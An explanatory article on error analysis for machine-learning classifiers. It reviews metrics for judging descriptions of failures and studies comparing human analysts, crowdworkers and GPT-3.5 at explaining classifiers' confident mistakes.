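# Can language models replace human error analysis? The evidence on their descriptions of why classifiers fail

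## What error analysis produces and how a description of failures can be judged

Error analysis means reading a machine-learning model's mistakes and describing what kinds there are and what causes them. Developers do it to decide what to fix next, and sometimes to warn the people who will use the model. For most of the field's history, people did this work. A large language model (LLM), a program that responds to written instructions with text, can now describe what the mistakes in a list have in common. Whether its description can replace an analyst's depends on what the analyst does and what makes a description of failures good.

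Most of the direct evidence concerns classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into a fixed set of labels, such as "cat" or "dog" for photographs and "positive" or "negative" for film reviews. A misclassification is an input that gets the wrong label. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) treats a classifier as a black box that returns a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each input. If the scores are accurate, labels with a score of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. The output contains no reason for the label, so anyone who wants to know why the classifier went wrong has to work it out from the mistakes.

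### From a pile of mistakes to a sentence

*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022), a handbook for developers, describes the manual procedure using a cat detector as an example. The developer collects about 100 images that the detector got wrong and makes a spreadsheet with one row per image and one column per suspected kind of mistake, such as dogs, great cats or blurry pictures. A lion photographed on a rainy day gets two ticks, one for great cats and one for blurry pictures, so the column percentages can add up to more than 100. The developer can also add columns along the way. After a dozen images, they may notice that many of the pictures have gone through an Instagram filter, add a column for that, and go back over the earlier images.

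The next step is to count the mistakes of each kind. If a detector is 90% accurate and dogs make up 5% of its mistakes, a perfect fix for dogs would raise its accuracy only to 90.5%, compared with 95% if dogs made up half. Ng calls this share a ceiling on what a fix can achieve.

Some apparent errors are mistakes in the labels. In Ng's example, bad labels account for 6% of the errors when the detector is 90% accurate. Once it reaches 98%, the same bad labels account for 30% of the remaining errors, and an analyst who looks for a pattern in those is explaining labelling mistakes rather than failures of the detector. Ng also expects error analysis to help less on tasks that people do badly, because the analyst has trouble seeing why an answer was wrong.

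Error analysis produces one or more failure hypotheses, which are statements about which inputs a model fails on or why it fails on them. "The detector fails on blurry pictures" describes the inputs, while "The detector fails because its training pictures were all sharp" gives a cause, which counting ticks in a spreadsheet cannot establish. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) objects to hypotheses such as "the model is bad on long questions" because two readers will disagree about what counts as long. Writing "longer than 20 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one) avoids this by setting an exact cutoff.

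Software can do some of the grouping. A slice is a subset of the data whose members share a describable feature, and slice discovery algorithms look for coherent slices on which a model does badly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires that the model underperform on a slice and that the slice's members belong together. A random handful of errors meets only the first requirement. Most of these algorithms return groups of examples without the written description that people act on. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a company testing a self-driving car. The company can send the car to collect more footage in snowy regions only after someone has looked at a group of photographs and written down that the detector misses stop signs in snow.

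### Mistakes made with high confidence

Lakkaraju and colleagues call a classifier's low-confidence mistakes known unknowns. If a classifier wrongly labels a photograph "cat" with a confidence of 0.52, for example, a cautious system could have passed that photograph to a person. An unknown unknown is a wrong prediction made with high confidence, so the output gives no sign of the error. Their example is a classifier trained on photographs of black dogs, white cats and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two classes perfectly in those photographs, so the classifier may learn to use colour rather than features such as noses or whiskers. It would then label white dogs "cat" with high confidence.

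Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, define an unknown unknown as a wrong prediction made with confidence at or above a threshold, which they set at 0.65. This threshold is a convention, and it is fairly low. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, point out that a classifier with accurate scores will be wrong on about 35% of the predictions it makes at that confidence. Many unknown unknowns are therefore mistakes that should be expected given the confidence scores. Maurer and Bennette prefer to look for overconfidence, which they define as the confidence score minus the actual rate of correct answers. If 100 predictions at 0.65 contain 35 mistakes, overconfidence is zero; if they contain 50, it is 0.15.

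Confident mistakes tend to cluster, because a gap in the training data affects every input of the missing kind. A blind spot is a region of similar inputs, such as white dogs, on which a model makes many unknown unknowns. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) uses the term more broadly, for any coherent set of images on which a classifier does significantly worse than on the rest, regardless of its confidence.

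Because mistakes clump, it is also worthwhile to generalise from a few of them. Lippmann and colleagues, who compared people with the language model GPT-3.5, distinguish two ways of doing so. Abstraction means forming a failure hypothesis that generalises from mistakes already seen. For example, three white dogs labelled "cat" suggest that the classifier relies on colour. Extrapolation, also called exploration, means proposing a different failure hypothesis for mistakes not yet seen. If most of the cats in the training photographs sat on sofas and most of the dogs stood on grass, the same analyst might guess that the classifier also relies on the background. An analyst can check an abstraction against the mistakes already seen, but needs new inputs to test an extrapolation.

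### Five things "a good description" can mean

People judge descriptions of failures by at least five criteria, and a description can meet one while failing the others.

A description of failures can be judged by whether it matches what a human analyst wrote about the same mistakes. This is convenient where human reports already exist, but comparing the words is not enough. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) study explanations of software failures rather than classifier errors. They note that correct explanations can differ a great deal in wording, while a wrong one can overlap with the reference and still miss the causal link. For example, "fails on sarcasm" and "takes ironic praise literally" mean nearly the same thing but share no content words. Researchers therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores whether two descriptions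 match or whether an output is good. Porbeck and colleagues warn that such a judge may favour longer answers or apply its criteria unevenly. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, add that a score can change when only the judge has changed. Even a perfect match with the analyst's description does not make a description correct, because the analyst may be wrong.

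A description may also be true, in the plain sense that the model does worse on the inputs described than it does overall. Let N be the number of all inputs and W the number that the model gets wrong. Let n be the number of inputs that fit the description, and w the number of wrong ones among those n. Johnson and colleagues measure the difference in accuracy, the performance gap:

performance gap = (N − W) / N − (n − w) / n

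They count a hypothesis as correct when the gap exceeds a threshold that the analyst chooses. With a threshold of 0.2, accuracy on the described inputs has to lie more than 20 percentage points below accuracy on all inputs. (In their own setting "all inputs" means all images of one true class, such as every photograph that contains a stop sign.)

The formula needs n, so somebody must first decide which inputs fit the description, among the successes as well as the errors. This is slow, but skipping it gives badly wrong answers. Plumb and colleagues imagine a classifier that is 90% accurate on photographs of zebras with people. An algorithm that returns only the misclassified tenth could persuade a reader that accuracy on such photographs is zero. For this reason, *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) treats generating hypotheses and validating them as separate jobs. A false hypothesis also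 wastes money. If the self-driving car's detector does just as well in snow, the extra footage was unnecessary, and retraining on it may make the detector worse elsewhere.

A true description can still be of little use if it fits only a few errors, or if it fits a great many errors along with an even greater number of successes. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, who work with language models that answer questions, use two numbers for this:

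coverage = w / W

error ratio = w / (n − w)

Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall under the description, which is the same as Ng's ceiling. The error ratio is the number of wrong predictions divided by the number of correct ones, among inputs that fit the description. A ratio of 1.0 means that the model is wrong half the time on such inputs, 0.5 means one time in three, and 0.33 means one time in four. Stringham and colleagues use 0.5 as their cut-off for a pattern worth teaching to users, but add that in medical diagnosis 0.33 might already deserve a warning. Very high coverage can be a bad sign, because a description as broad as "complex problem solving" may cover most of a model's errors without helping anyone judge when to be careful.

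For one model on one dataset, the performance gap and the error ratio both depend only on the fraction w / n, so they always rank descriptions in the same order. Coverage can rank them differently.

None of these three numbers measures whether a feature causes failures. Porbeck and colleagues require an explanation to identify what would have to change for the failure to disappear, and a feature can accompany failures without passing that test. Wu and colleagues give an example from a system that answers questions by picking out a phrase in a passage. Asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, the system picks John Debney, who arranged the 1996 version, when the right answer is Murray Gold. Debney's name may have distracted the system, it may have failed to combine information from several sentences, or both. An analyst who settles for the most striking explanation can't know which.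 A counterfactual test changes only the suspected cause in an input and checks whether the prediction changes. In this case, the analyst would remove Debney's name from the passage and ask the question again.

Finally, a description may help someone predict or repair failures. Stringham and colleagues propose measuring whether a person who knows the failure patterns can predict which inputs the model is likely to get wrong. For Ng, the most helpful category is one that the developer has some idea how to fix. A feature that merely accompanies the failures is enough to predict them as long as the association holds, but a repair aimed at that feature does not correct the underlying fault.

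### One classifier and its 100 errors

Suppose a sentiment classifier, which labels film reviews as positive or negative, makes 100 errors on 1,000 reviews, for an accuracy of 0.90. One analyst reads the errors and writes that the classifier fails on sarcastic reviews. Another writes that it fails on long reviews, defined as those with more than 300 words. Someone then marks which of all 1,000 reviews fit each description.

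| Description | Reviews that fit | Errors among them | Coverage | Error ratio | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic reviews | 60 | 30 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Long reviews | 400 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| All reviews | 1,000 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0 |

Long reviews account for 60 of the 100 errors, so an analyst who looked only at the errors would have ranked them first. But 40% of all reviews are long, so about 40 of the errors would be in long reviews even if length made no difference. Sarcastic reviews make up 6% of the data and account for 30 of the errors. With a threshold of 0.2 on the performance gap, "sarcastic" counts as a correct hypothesis and "long" does not.

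The second description looks weaker, but it can still help a developer who has an idea for improving results on long reviews. If the classifier failed on long reviews only as often as on short ones (40 in 600), it would make about 33 fewer errors. If it failed on sarcastic reviews only as often as on the rest, it would make about 26 fewer. The second description is a poor guide for a user who wants to know when to distrust the classifier, because ignoring its label on every long review would discard 340 correct labels along with 60 wrong ones. Ignoring its label on every sarcastic review would discard 30 of each.

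If each of the 60 sarcastic reviews contained an exclamation mark and no other review did, "reviews with exclamation marks" would pick out the same 60 reviews with the same 30 errors. Coverage, error ratio and performance gap would be identical, so no further counting on these 1,000 reviews could separate the two descriptions. Separating them requires editing the text. For example, the classifier might label this negative review positive: "Great, two more hours I will never get back!" The first edit replaces the exclamation mark with a full stop. If the label flips to negative, and the same happens across most of the 30 errors, the punctuation was causing the errors. If the label stays the same, the next edit restores the mark and removes the sarcasm: "Dreadful, two more hours I will never get back!" A flip here is evidence for sarcasm, but it is less clear because the edit also replaces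 a word of praise with a word of blame. If both edits flip the label, or neither does, some third feature is at work.

Either description is good enough for a user as long as sarcastic reviewers keep using exclamation marks, but the developer needs to know which feature causes the errors. Stripping out punctuation takes an afternoon and won't help if the cause is sarcasm, which probably calls for new training data.

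### Which part of the work a model would replace

People and language models already share the work of error analysis. *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) describes a routine for developers of applications built on language models, which produce text rather than labels. A person who knows the subject reads at least 30 records of the system at work and writes free-form notes on what went wrong before looking at any suggestions from an AI agent. Someone then sorts the notes into categories and counts them, and a language model may help. Next, the agent searches the remaining records for more cases of each failure, and the person accepts or rejects what it finds. This continues until reading more records reveals no new kinds of failure. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool in which the agent also revises the categories while the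 person is still annotating and picks the next records to read. Husain still calls error analysis the most human-intensive part of evaluating such systems.

A claim that a language model can replace the human analyst may refer to the first reading of the errors, the grouping, the guess at causes or the final judgement on whether a description holds. The evidence differs for each. Agreement with earlier reports written by people mainly tests the reading and the grouping. A guess at causes has to be tested by editing inputs and checking whether the classifier's predictions change as expected. A model that makes the final judgement is an LLM judge, and someone has to check its judgements too.

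## How well people describe model failures

To compare a language model with human analysts, it helps to know how often the analysts are right. In a controlled study, Johnson and colleagues asked 15 people to describe where an object detector fails, then compared each description with the detector's actual accuracy. About half of the descriptions they could check were true.

### Fifteen participants and 180 hypotheses

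The detector reports which of 91 kinds of everyday object appear in a photograph. Johnson and colleagues trained it on COCO, a large public collection of photographs, and picked five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They counted a photograph as an error if the detector missed the object in it.

For each object, the researchers made 12 groups of photographs, with four groups from each of three sources. Two sources were the slice discovery algorithms Domino and PlaneSpot. Both turn each photograph into a list of numbers, so that similar photographs get similar numbers, and then look for clusters with many errors. Domino takes its numbers from CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. PlaneSpot takes them from the detector and adds the detector's confidence. The third source was a random sample of errors, to imitate a developer who scrolls through mistakes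 in no particular order.

There were 60 groups, 40 of them slices from the algorithms. The participants were computer science students who had either taken a graduate course in machine learning or a related field, or worked in one. Each saw 12 groups without knowing where they came from. For each group, the participant looked at 20 photographs with the errors outlined in red, described one kind of photograph on which the detector does badly, and marked the photographs that fit the description. Three people saw each group, which gave 180 hypotheses in total.

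To check a hypothesis such as "people feeding a giraffe", the researchers had CLIP rank the giraffe photographs by how well they fit the words. They then checked the top-ranked photographs by hand and kept up to 40 that matched, excluding those where people stood near a giraffe without food. They compared the detector's accuracy on these photographs with its accuracy on 100 typical giraffe photographs, and called the hypothesis correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. They left out 44 of the 180 hypotheses because they found fewer than 15 matching photographs for each, so the results cover common scenes better than rare ones.

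Of the other 136 hypotheses, 70 (51%) were correct. The share was 35% for random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot slices and 73% for Domino slices. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The same people were about twice as likely to be right when an algorithm had sorted the errors well. A language model given Domino's slices should therefore be compared with people given the same slices.

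The percentages also depend on how the researchers did the checking, which they tried in two other ways:

| What participants saw | Main check | Compared with all photographs of the object | Same comparison, different search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot slices | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino slices | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All hypotheses | 51% | 37% | 68% |

The second check is stricter because the "typical" photographs that CLIP picks tend to be easy ones. The detector found the broccoli in 88% of them but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs, and starting from the lower figure leaves less room for a gap. In the third check, the researchers ranked photographs by how much better they fit the hypothesis than the object's name alone. This method found harder photographs, so more hypotheses passed. The three sources kept the same order in every check, which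 makes the ranking more trustworthy than any single percentage.

The study covered only 15 students, one detector and photographs of familiar things. Johnson and colleagues point out that clinicians or content moderators, who know their own data well, might interpret slices differently. The participants also couldn't look up more photographs, though several wanted to. One wrote that it would have helped to "see how good my label (hypothesis) was". Developers can usually do this at work, so the study may underestimate what people achieve with ordinary tools.

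### A description can fit the examples and be false

Participants marked about 13 of the 20 photographs as fitting their description when either algorithm had produced the slice, and about 9 when the slice was a random sample of errors. They also found the algorithms' slices easier to describe. Earlier researchers had treated such coherence as a sign that a slice was useful, because they assumed that a description fitting most of a slice identifies a real weakness.

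Johnson and colleagues found no connection between how many photographs matched a hypothesis and whether it was correct. Among the algorithms' slices, the correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship. Of the hypotheses that fit at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses about these slices.

Their explanation is that the algorithms look for errors, and so may return an unrepresentative sample of a group on which the detector does well overall. Plumb and colleagues' zebra example works the same way. A participant who sees only the sample cannot notice this, and neither can a language model given the same 20 photographs. A description that fits every example in the model's prompt may therefore still be false.

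### Different people, different descriptions

Three people described each of the algorithms' 40 slices. To find out whether they had described the same thing, Johnson and colleagues asked two annotators to mark which descriptions were synonymous, meaning that any photograph that fits one also fits the other. "Black-and-white photos of giraffes" and "giraffes in greyscale" are synonymous, but "children eating broccoli" and "broccoli and small children" are not, because a child can sit next to broccoli without eating it.

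All three participants gave synonymous descriptions for only 25% of the slices, including one that showed broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different. Comparing the three descriptions of each slice gives 120 pairs in total. Johnson and colleagues counted a pair as agreement if at least one annotator judged it synonymous, which gave 48 pairs. The annotators disagreed about 22 of these, so counting only the undisputed pairs would have left 26.

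Some of this disagreement probably comes from the instructions. In Johnson and colleagues' pilot studies, people could write whatever they liked, and they often named two groups, such as "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". The final instructions allowed only one group per slice, so two people who noticed both groups may have written down different ones.

Agreement with one person is a poor measure of whether a language model's description of a slice is true, because people often disagree with each other. A second participant's description would have matched the first's 40% of the time (48 of 120), or 22% under the stricter rule, although 61% of the checkable hypotheses about these slices were true. A model that also scored 40% would be no worse than a person at agreeing with people, but we would still know little about how many of its descriptions were true. It could differ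 from the participant and still be right, since a detector can be bad at both silhouetted giraffes and giraffes beside zebras, and it could match the participant when both are wrong. Checking the description against the detector's accuracy is a better test. Where only human reports are available, a researcher needs at least two for the same errors, to see how well people match each other.

### Do experts agree more?

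Wu and colleagues tested people with more experience, using a published error analysis of BiDAF, the question-answering system in their *Doctor Who* example. The original analysts had sorted 50 of its errors by hand into named categories. Samples of this size are common. The ten published analyses that Wu and colleagues surveyed each covered between 50 and 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total.

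Ten specialists, who had each built one to six question-answering systems of this kind, read the published descriptions and then tried to reproduce two of the categories across all of BiDAF's errors. They used Errudite, a tool that takes a category written as an exact search query and returns every matching input, including those the system answered correctly.

Ten specialists interpreted the category "imprecise answer boundaries" so differently that it covered anywhere from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors. The category describes cases where the system finds roughly the right phrase but starts or stops in the wrong place. One specialist counted answers that were off by at most two words or word pieces on either side, which covered 22.1% of errors. Another required a high overlap with the correct answer without an exact match, which covered 13.8%. Yet the specialists' average confidence that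 they had reproduced the category faithfully was 4.8 out of 5, compared with only 2.8 for a vaguer category, errors that require combining several sentences. Their confidence evidently depended on how clear the label sounded to each of them, and did not indicate whether others had read it differently.

Exact queries also led four of the ten specialists to reject or revise a hypothesis. They had believed that BiDAF gets distracted by other names or numbers of the same type as the right answer, as in the *Doctor Who* example. The errors seemed to support this, since 192 of them (5.7%) fit the pattern. But BiDAF's accuracy was 79% when such distractors were present and 80% on all questions whose answer is a name, number or similar item, so distractors barely lowered it.

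Wu and colleagues then replaced the wrongly chosen phrase in those 192 passages with a meaningless symbol. BiDAF switched to the right answer in 48% of cases, chose the same place in the passage in 23%, and picked another wrong phrase in 29%. The distractor therefore caused many of these errors, even though "BiDAF is bad at passages with distractors" is a false description of where it fails. An analyst who reads only the errors can't distinguish between these two claims.

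More recent studies of expert consistency mostly concern systems that generate text or carry out tasks in many steps, known as agents. They usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappas are fairly high when analysts apply a fixed list of error types. In *SpatialViz-Bench* (2025), which covers visual puzzles, annotators sorted 100 failures into six types with an average kappa of 0.88. Agreement was perfect for calculation errors and lowest, at 0.75, for errors of method. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), law students used nine error types to label 480 answers to questions about Vietnamese legal texts, and reached a kappa of 0.72 before any discussion. This is one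 of the few results from people trained in the subject rather than in machine learning.

Analysts often don't agree this closely at first. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), agreement was initially only 0.3 to 0.4, because the analysts drew the boundaries between fine-grained categories differently, and later checks gave 0.61 to 0.79. Three experts in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) needed five rounds of labelling and revising their categories to reach 0.85. High agreement after such a process shows that the experts have learned to use the same definitions, but their diagnoses could still be wrong. These scores also measure agreement on choosing a label, which is easier than coming up with a description, as Johnson and colleagues asked their participants to do.

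Experts take a long time to find the cause of a failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked three experts to name the agent and the step responsible for each of 184 failures in multi-agent systems. They defined the responsible step as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The experts spent 23 to 31 hours each, or about 27 minutes of expert time per failure, and marked 15% to 30% of their own answers as uncertain. *CodeTracer* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.73 for a similar task with coding agents, in which annotators traced the problem backwards from the failed test one step at a time.

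Agreement between human raters is an important baseline for evaluating an LLM judge. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a judge that labelled agents' failures reached a kappa of 0.51 with the human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two human raters reached only 0.66 with each other.

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, shows how a second human rater can change the diagnosis. Native speakers of eleven languages read language models' wrong answers to maths problems and judged whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. An LLM judge labelled the same 142 answers and agreed with them on 50.7%, compared with 45.7% expected by chance (kappa about 0.09). The low agreement could mean that the category was too vague or that the judge applied it badly.

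Beesetty then had a second native speaker of each language label the same answers. On the 121 answers that both people labelled definitely, they agreed at 0.66, while each agreed with the judge at less than 0.1. The category was usable, so the problem lay with the judge. When Beesetty gave the same model the exact instructions that the people had received, its agreement with the second group rose to 0.64 on the answers it did label. Most of the gap had come from the original prompt. However, both groups of people had seen the same worked example, which may have led them to the same narrow reading of the category.

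### Asking users why a model failed

People who aren't developers can also describe failures. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, collected short written reports from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers wrote 163 reports on a classifier that decides whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses, explaining why they thought it had failed on particular photographs. The classifier was over 99% accurate. They wrote another 55 reports on errors in captions that a second system had written for pictures. Many mentioned frisbees, because the system kept describing standing dogs as holding one.

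Ten machine-learning practitioners then read the reports on the glasses classifier in Deblinder, a tool that places related terms from the reports near each other on a map. Each practitioner formed two or three hypotheses. Seven proposed thin, clear or missing rims, five proposed dark or tinted lenses, and four proposed covered eyes. No other hypothesis came from more than two people. This is more agreement than Johnson and colleagues saw, but the practitioners had all read the same reports, which already described suspected causes, and the researchers merged similar hypotheses before counting. Three practitioners were also unsure how specific to be, such as whether to write "face is obstructed" or "hair is covering their face", so two people can easily write different hypotheses while agreeing about what went wrong.

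Cabrera and colleagues warn that the reasons in such reports are subjective and may not be the real causes. If everyone with clear glasses frames in the misclassified photographs also wore their glasses low on the nose, a report that attributes the errors to the frames could be wrong. Deblinder therefore lets a developer search for new photographs that fit a hypothesis or run a counterfactual test, such as darkening the frames.

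To test whether the hypotheses were useful, they also retrained the classifier with 673 extra photographs, mostly of people with clear glasses or covered faces, and compared it with a version that got 644 ordinary extra photographs of people with and without glasses. The targeted photographs gave better results at almost every size of training set, although the advantage shrank as the set grew, so the practitioners had evidently found a real weakness. But the experiment tested their most popular ideas together, so it can't show which of them were right, and it covered only one classifier, whose task is easy to understand. Cabrera and colleagues expect reports of this kind to work badly for data such as financial records, where an ordinary user can't see what might have gone wrong.

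### Hunting for mistakes nobody has seen yet

All of these people started from errors that someone had already found. Unknown unknowns are harder to collect. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives the example of a classifier that keeps advertisements off web pages with hate speech. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains any. If the classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds of page, an inspector has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one with hate speech that it missed, and about 1,000 of those pages will be false alarms.

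The researchers turned the search into a game. Workers on Mechanical Turk submitted web addresses that they thought the classifier would get wrong, and other people checked the submissions. The base pay was tiny, but each mistake earned a bonus of up to 50 cents, and the bonus was larger when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer. The design took several attempts. In an early version, players mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as hate speech, because these were much easier to find than the hate speech it had missed. The researchers then split the game into separate tasks for the two kinds of mistake.

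In the final version, 27% of the pages that players submitted were real errors by the hate speech classifier. When students inspected a sample of pages spread evenly over the classifier's confidence scores, they found errors in 9%. For a second classifier, which detects adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. The players had some advantage in this comparison, because they could see the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page. The severity of the errors is more impressive, since in a quarter of those that the players found, the classifier had passed an offensive page as harmless with 100% confidence.

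The errors the players found also had something in common. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new classifier on some of them and it did well on the rest, which would be unlikely if the errors were unrelated. It did badly on the errors from the students' sample, so the two methods had uncovered different weaknesses. This is good evidence that ordinary people can find new kinds of failure when they have a reason to look. The study didn't test whether they can describe those failures, because the players submitted addresses and never had to write down what their finds had in common.

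Later projects also asked people to search for model errors. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* reports the results of a public challenge in 2020 whose organisers rewarded participants for finding photographs that leading image classifiers get wrong. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives workers a description to start from. An algorithm writes simple rules that approximate how a model reaches its confident predictions, and each worker's challenge is based on one of those rules.

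## A direct comparison of crowdworkers and a language model

Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), in *Illuminating Blind Spots*, asked 168 crowdworkers and the language model GPT-3.5 to explain a text classifier's confident mistakes, propose other mistakes it might make, and write new training examples based on their explanations. The researchers then retrained the classifier on those examples. On average, the model's examples removed about as many unknown unknowns as the crowdworkers' did, and they cost about one twenty-third as much.

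This is fairly direct evidence on whether a language model can replace people in error analysis, but it comes from how the classifier behaved after retraining. Nobody scored the explanations, and a bad explanation can still lead to a useful training example.

### Three tasks for people and the model

The study used two classifiers. BERT is a small language model with 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Llama 2 7B has 7 billion. The researchers trained both on three datasets:

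| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Training examples | New examples added | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | Whether two sentences mean the same | 3,668 | 73 | 1,725 |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive or negative | 25,000 | 500 | 12,500 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 104,743 | 2,095 | 5,463 |

To collect more confident mistakes, the researchers attacked the classifiers with two programs. TextFooler finds the words that matter most to a prediction and replaces them with synonyms until the classifier's label changes. DeepWordBug changes individual characters, producing something like typos. An attack counted only if the wrong label met the study's confidence threshold of 0.65 and the original label was still correct. The researchers checked the second condition by reading 100 altered texts, and all of them met it.

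People and GPT-3.5 then did three tasks:

1. Abstraction: read one original text and its altered version, and write a hypothesis about why the classifier got it wrong.
2. Extrapolation: read an existing hypothesis and propose a different pattern that could also cause mistakes.
3. Writing examples: use a hypothesis to write one new text for the training set, and label it.

Crowdworkers built only on hypotheses from other crowdworkers, and GPT-3.5 only on its own. The new examples, half from abstraction and half from extrapolation, increased the size of each training set by 2%. The researchers retrained the classifier on the larger set, attacked it again using test texts they had not used in the earlier steps, and counted the unknown unknowns.

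For comparison, Lippmann and colleagues also tried relabelling, which needs no hypotheses. They took misclassified texts they had already found, attached the correct labels and added them to the training set, up to the same 2%.

### One altered review, two explanations

One of the film reviews complains that a director uses stock footage in a "haphazard" manner. TextFooler changed the word to "thoughtless", and the classifier got the review wrong. Lippmann and colleagues print both explanations of this mistake:

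| Analyst | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Crowdworker | "Haphazard can be intentional, vs thoughtless is unplanned"; the new word suggests unwillingness more than lack of ability |
| GPT-3.5 | Replacing "specific adjectives" changes the review's sentiment, which helps to cause the error |

GPT-3.5's sentence looks more like a failure hypothesis, because it names a kind of change that could occur in other reviews. But "specific adjectives" could mean almost any adjective, and the claim about sentiment is doubtful because both words are criticisms. If the swap had changed the review's sentiment, the classifier might have been right to change the label. The crowdworker noticed a difference in meaning between the two words but didn't say where else it would matter. A developer couldn't use either description to search for matching reviews, and so couldn't compute a performance gap.

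Each hypothesis was also based on a single mistake, so nobody in this study had to sort errors into groups. An analyst following Ng's procedure reads about 100 mistakes and looks for what they share. The cause of each mistake was partly known in advance, because a program had produced them all by swapping synonyms or characters. One of the worked examples for crowdworkers attributed the error to replacing "story" with its synonym "narrative".

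The crowdworkers' best-known success involved a text in which an attack had changed the date "June 15" to "John 15". One crowdworker recognised a reference to a chapter of the Bible, which GPT-3.5 missed. Lippmann and colleagues consider this reference the most likely cause of the classifier's mistake. They conclude that the best human answers are better than the model's, but that many others are poor because participants misunderstood the task or lacked motivation.

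The Bible explanation is clever, but the researchers don't report testing it. They could have changed "John 15" to "Jean 15", which is just as odd as a date but has no biblical meaning, and checked whether the classifier still made the mistake. They also say that such rare insights can greatly reduce the number of unknown unknowns. To show that, they would have had to retrain the classifier with and without the examples that came from those insights.

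### The results

Two classifiers, three datasets and two attacks give 12 configurations. The table shows the number of unknown unknowns in each, before and after retraining, with the percentage change in brackets.

| Dataset, classifier, attack | Before | Relabelling | GPT-3.5's examples | Crowdworkers' examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC, BERT, TextFooler | 952 | 911 | 851 (−10.6) | 418 (−56.1) |
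| MRPC, BERT, DeepWordBug | 936 | 898 | 882 (−5.8) | 802 (−14.3) |
| MRPC, Llama, TextFooler | 301 | 277 | 149 (−50.5) | 144 (−52.2) |
| MRPC, Llama, DeepWordBug | 293 | 268 | 164 (−44.0) | 140 (−52.2) |
| IMDB, BERT, TextFooler | 1,882 | 1,732 | 1,241 (−34.1) | 1,518 (−19.3) |
| IMDB, BERT, DeepWordBug | 1,682 | 1,621 | 1,448 (−13.9) | 1,412 (−16.1) |
| IMDB, Llama, TextFooler | 892 | 781 | 604 (−32.3) | 658 (−26.2) |
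| IMDB, Llama, DeepWordBug | 810 | 742 | 689 (−14.9) | 702 (−13.3) |
| QNLI, BERT, TextFooler | 1,923 | 1,796 | 1,536 (−20.1) | 2,028 (+5.5) |
| QNLI, BERT, DeepWordBug | 2,597 | 1,907 | 1,746 (−32.8) | 2,325 (−10.5) |
| QNLI, Llama, TextFooler | 879 | 856 | 741 (−15.7) | 857 (−2.5) |
| QNLI, Llama, DeepWordBug | 952 | 929 | 890 (−6.5) | 924 (−2.9) |
| Total | 14,099 | 12,718 | 10,941 (−22.4) | 11,928 (−15.4) |

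Accuracy on unaltered texts changed by less than one percentage point with either kind of new example.

The 2025 version of the study by Lippmann and colleagues gives two different pairs of average reductions. The introduction gives 22.37% for GPT-3.5 and 15.78% for people, which suggests a clear advantage for the model. The results section gives 23.43% and 21.68%, which are nearly equal. Their slides for the ORIGen workshop (2025) use only the second pair.

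The second pair is what comes out if each configuration counts equally:

GPT-3.5: (10.6 + 5.8 + 50.5 + 44.0 + 34.1 + 13.9 + 32.3 + 14.9 + 20.1 + 32.8 + 15.7 + 6.5) / 12 = 281.2 / 12 = 23.4%

Crowdworkers: (56.1 + 14.3 + 52.2 + 52.2 + 19.3 + 16.1 + 26.2 + 13.3 − 5.5 + 10.5 + 2.5 + 2.9) / 12 = 260.1 / 12 = 21.7%

Pooling all the errors instead gives roughly the headline figures, though not exactly:

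GPT-3.5: (14,099 − 10,941) / 14,099 = 22.4%

Crowdworkers: (14,099 − 11,928) / 14,099 = 15.4%

Pooling gives the most weight to the configurations with the most errors. QNLI, where people did worst, accounts for 45% of all errors, while MRPC, where they did best, accounts for 18%. Since the number of errors depends partly on how many test examples a dataset has, the equal-weight average is a fairer way to compare people with the model.

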